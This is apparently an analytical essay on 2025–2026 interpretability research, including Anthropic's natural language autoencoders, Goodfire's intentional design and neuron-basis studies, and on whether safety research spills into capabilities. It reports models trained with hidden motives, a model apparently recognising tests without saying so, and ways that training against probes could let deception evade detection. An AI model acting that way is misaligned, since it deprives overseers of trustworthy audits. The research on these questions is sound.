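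Research on detecting secret loyalties would also test the narrow-target explanation. If auditors learn to find these loyalties reliably and developers still gain nothing in performance, the target will have correctly predicted low spillover. The 2026 audits are too unreliable to provide that evidence, since even the best tool in *AuditBench* failed in 42% of attempts.

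## Tools that serve either target, 2025 and 2026

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty usually has to guess what the loyalty might be, then test the guess with a probe or a series of questions. In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool that doesn't need the guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method, which turns an activation into ordinary text, whatever the activation contains. The researchers used it to search for a hidden motive and to find out why a model sometimes answered in the wrong language.

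### Activations put into words

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies activations. The verbalizer takes an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only that description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*:

h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the verbalizer and the reconstructor for bringing *ĥ* close to *h*. This avoids the need for labeled descriptions, since nobody knows the correct description of an activation. If a description omits something important, the reconstructor has too little information to recover *h* accurately, and the score drops.

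For example, the description "this is a poem" fits a huge number of activations, so the reconstructor could only produce a rough average of them. A description such as "the next line of this couplet will end in 'rabbit'" fits far fewer. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the descriptions showed "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model wrote it.

A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations, but it uses features that somebody has to label afterwards, while this method uses a description that is already readable. The score measures how good the reconstruction is, not whether the description is true, so an invented detail presumably lowers the score only slightly when the rest of the description is informative enough. One description included phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" that were not in the input text. Anyone can find that kind of error by checking the input, but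 a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

### A hidden motive and a language fault

Anthropic tested the tool on a safety property using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that produces dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor succeeds by naming the motivation behind these habits. Earlier interpretability tools had helped auditors succeed by helping them find the training data that caused it. This time the auditors had no access to that data, because real misalignment might leave little or no such data to find.

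Auditors won 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. That is at least a fourfold improvement. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct answer 72–80% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it.

The wrong-language fault occurred in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The tool helped researchers find the training data that caused it. Few people would call this a safety failure, but customers could reasonably complain if they asked a question in English and got an answer in Russian. This is an example of how a tool for auditing models could also help developers clean their data, a possibility raised earlier.

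How much Anthropic gained is unclear. Engineers could also have searched the training data for English questions with foreign-language answers, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the repair would have taken without the tool. The tool might have saved a few days of work on one fault. Still, the case shows that a method for reading hidden motives can help a developer almost immediately, without a second team adapting it.

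One set of readings is relevant to both targets. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without mentioning it. The descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. They also showed them on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming ability, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. This matters to a safety researcher who wants to know whether the model behaves well only in tests, and it might matter to a product manager who wants to know whether the benchmark score predicts how well the model will code for customers. Anthropic doesn't report whether recognising the benchmark changed the score, so the product manager's question is still open.

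The compute required limits both uses, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 3 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, but is trying to reduce the compute the method needs. It has also released the training code and trained versions for several open models, so other developers can look for faults in their own models.

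### Choosing what a model learns

Natural language autoencoders help people read a model after training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from February 2026, proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns during training, which the company calls intentional design.

Goodfire wants to split each training step into parts with readable labels, then let the developer choose which parts to keep. Its example is a set of texts in which somebody solves simple maths problems while talking like a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. In ordinary training, a developer can keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk only by changing the data or the reward.

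To see what a text would teach, Goodfire starts with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Training computes a gradient, which indicates how the loss would change if each activation changed slightly. The score of feature *f* is then

score(f) = average over tokens *t* of z(f, t) × (d(f) · g(t))

where *z* is the feature's strength at that token, *d* is its direction, *g* is the gradient, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

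This example uses invented numbers. The text has two tokens, and the sign of *g* is set so that a positive score means training would strengthen the feature.

| Feature | Strength at each token | d · g at each token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 2, 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Arithmetic | 0, 3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model learns the pirate behaviour from this text more strongly than the maths. Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not fix this, because the model learns to express the same thing in another way.

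Preventative steering, one of the methods Goodfire lists as an inspiration, works less directly. The developer adds the pirate direction to the activations during training, so the model already sounds like a pirate and its weights don't need to change to produce that style. After training, the developer stops adding the direction. Goodfire calls the general principle "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the algorithm that computes the gradients).

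Goodfire expects two benefits from the same approach. Because an expert's written comment contains far more information than a single reward, models should learn from fewer examples, which is a capability gain. Developers should also be able to align the training process itself, for instance by having a language model with a written set of principles decide what to learn from each text. Filtering out bad lessons this way would be a safety gain.

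Goodfire likewise uses its platform both to improve customers' models and to monitor them in production. Any capability gain from intentional design could count as spillover only from the earlier research on sparse autoencoders, much of which was aimed at safety.

There is little evidence yet about how large either benefit would be. Goodfire concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem by other means, such as rewriting the solutions without pirate speech, and that its current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours. Its early demonstration, which reduced hallucinations in Gemma, used probes to set rewards and didn't sort the parts of a gradient, so it is only a weak test of the more ambitious plan.

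### What would be left to test with

The main objection concerns safety tools rather than capabilities. If developers train a model to look good to an interpretability tool, they can no longer trust that tool to check it. According to a commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a developer who trains on a model's answers can still look for trouble in its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning too can still look in its activations. The commenter considers internals a special case because a developer who also trains on the activations has nothing left to examine.

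Nanda replied that "internals" covers many things, so a simple probe might stop working while a more complex probe, or a probe for another concept, still gives accurate results. Goodfire proposes to use this by training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools must need little compute because they run constantly, while a final test can use more. By that logic, natural language autoencoders belong in testing, and the compute they need currently helps keep them out of training. Making them more efficient is a sensible engineering goal, but it would remove that obstacle. Goodfire also acknowledges that its most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so if one breaks, several could.

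Another weakness is that a developer can only refuse lessons that are labeled correctly, so the model still learns anything in a text that the tool misses. The pirate example makes this problem look easier than it is, because anyone can tell when a model still talks like a pirate.

Nanda expects the danger to depend on how much the model gains from getting around the intervention. A model can do maths well in plain English, so a fairly weak obstacle may be enough to discourage the pirate speech. If cheating is the only way to get a high reward, the obstacle has to be much stronger.

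He also suspects that training on internals for pure capabilities would damage audits less than training on them for safety. Training a model to write code without needless error handling, for example, would leave whatever the activations contain about deception largely unchanged, while training against deception itself could make it harder to detect. If he is right, the target does predict a harm other than spillover, and that harm is greater when the target is safety.

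It isn't clear how soon any of this will affect leading models. Nanda thought large AI companies would need a major gain to justify the trouble of changing their heavily optimised training systems. One commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda granted that this version was easier. Another commenter feared that companies would adopt any useful technique unless somebody had already shown that it does harm, when the burden should be on showing that it's safe.

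### Are single neurons readable after all?

Both of these tools train an extra model to interpret the original. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this may often be unnecessary. Cammarata wrote that the field turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but that it had misread that evidence.

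The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a pointed V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames.

Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise this way, with a neuron learning one thing and then adding related cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

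In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In InceptionV1, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of last-layer neurons that are easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%, without changing the model's size or training data.

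Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, far below the language-model figures, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has since returned to GPT-2 XL and thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood.

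With 500 neurons, chance could move the estimate by about 4 percentage points in either direction, but changing the definition could move it much further. Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also activates weakly for his associates and MAGA hats. Cammarata offers the 90% as a rough guide and doesn't want anyone to optimise it.

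Nanda thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He also doubts that knowing what each neuron does would fully explain the model. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with something that represents socks, so an auditor could label both correctly and still miss the plan.

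### Testing the claim about neurons

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reported more systematic tests on an open Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in those experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than any other, though some had a mixture of roles.

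Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage when the alternative was random text. Random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to, so this test is easier than telling apart two passages about similar subjects would be.

A 2.9% rise in loss is small for most purposes, but it is an average over many texts. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability. A computation that matters in one conversation in a million would barely affect that average, so the discarded activations could still be important to a safety auditor.

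inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. The falling share favours Cammarata's description of larger models as cleaner. The rising number means more work for anyone who wants to explain what a large model did.

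Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, which partly answers the complaint that neurons mix concepts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

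A general map of neurons can serve safety directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training a new tool. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

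The most obvious way this work could improve capabilities is by letting developers avoid computing most of a model's expert activations, since a model can do nearly as well with 7.8% of them. That would require a method that predicts, with little compute, which neurons will matter, and none of these four publications demonstrates one. The experiment ranks the activations after computing them, so it saves at most the later step of adding up their contributions.

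### Mapping everything to find one thing

Cammarata thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than only the parts people care about most. Each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as each crossword answer limits the words that cross it. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

He uses deception as his example. The word is a useful place to start, but the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure than one word can capture, and finding it requires examining the model. The deception probe that flagged a truthful spokesperson and harmless fiction is some evidence for this. Playing a role, stating a falsehood and intending to mislead may involve different components, and a probe for "deception" could easily fail to distinguish them.

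If Cammarata is right, a team that wants to detect deception should begin with general-mechanism research, because deception isn't a single thing to find. The resulting map would be just as useful to people with other goals. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay published within days of Cammarata's, imagines developers turning down a model's tendency to cheat and turning up the qualities they want. It compares AI today to the years when people could build steam engines but had no thermodynamics to explain them. Since a theory of engines is useful to anyone who wants a better engine, the comparison also fits the 2023 objection that alignment and capabilities share one technology tree.

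So far this is only a hypothesis. The essay and the companion paper don't show that a map of neurons detects deception better than a probe, and auditors might be able to ignore the finer structure of deception. Cammarata says it is highly speculative that his approach may provide most of what interpretability needs.

### Google DeepMind's change of approach

Nanda's team had gone the other way ten months earlier. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter more directly for making advanced AI safe. It wanted researchers to choose a concrete goal and measure their progress on a test task, such as finding the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning,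 or using a probe, and inventing a new technique only if those fail.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme the same month. He argued that a real understanding of mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, and so can show, for example, whether a model is scheming. He also thought that knowledge of why a method works is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give warning before the method fails. A team that chooses its tasks based on current models risks getting good at problems that future models won't have.

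Cammarata's work has strengthened that criticism. It came from years of interest in a question with no immediate use, and it produced neurons that Shone and Dunlap could apply to safety tasks within six weeks. But their results also show why DeepMind's team insists on test tasks. Trained classifiers usually still detected harmful text better than the neurons did, and nobody could have learned that from the share of neurons with one main job.

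The change of approach altered what people worked on without requiring a special safety tool, so a target can direct effort even when it doesn't determine the technique. Anyone can use probes and steering, but a researcher who spends a year using them to look for hidden goals isn't spending that year on long-context memory.

A task that measures safety benefit directs effort imprecisely, because it doesn't measure capability benefit and a team can do well on it with a method that improves both. Preventing reward hacking, which Nanda counts as both safety and capabilities work, is a typical example.

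### Sorting by tool, question or release

People who contrast general-mechanism research with safety-property research may mean that the two differ in their tools, their questions, or their published results. The cases from 2025 and 2026 have different implications for each of these claims.

The tools a project uses don't show whether it targets safety properties or general mechanisms. Researchers used natural language autoencoders to find a hidden motive and a fault in the training data, and they used neurons from a general map as detectors and steering directions. Probes had already served both targets. Some tools may still be more useful to engineers than others because they differ in cost and reliability, but those differences don't follow the boundary between safety and general mechanisms.

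Sorting by question works better, at least for the first use of a finding. An engineer who learns why a model answers in the wrong language can fix a product, but little of what an auditor learns about why a model recommends chocolate would help improve another model. This difference can shrink quickly once the tool becomes public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams improve the same tool and each uses it to answer ten questions. One team studies hidden goals, and one of its answers happens to improve a product. The other studies users' complaints, and eight of its answers improve a product. Both teams then release the tool, and outsiders use each release to make 40 further improvements.

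| Team's question | Improvements from its own answers | Improvements by outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Users' complaints | 8 | 40 | 48 |

The second team causes eight times as many improvements as the first without the releases, but only 1.17 times as many with them. The question still predicts what each team learns, but most of the spillover now comes from the tool, which is the same for both.

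Anthropic published an audit result, which is of little use to someone building a stronger model, and working code, which might be of considerable use. Both came from one project with one stated purpose, so a single label for the whole project would be wrong for one of them. Classifying each release separately avoids this error, and is close to the advice in the 2023 post on publication to judge each piece of work by what others could do with it.

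However, a company can benefit from its own research without publishing it. Anthropic could trace the wrong-language fault before anyone outside had the tool. The sorting also comes too late for a funder, who has to decide whether to pay for a project before there is anything to release. At that stage, the funder can ask what the researchers want to learn and whether they will need to build a new general-purpose tool.
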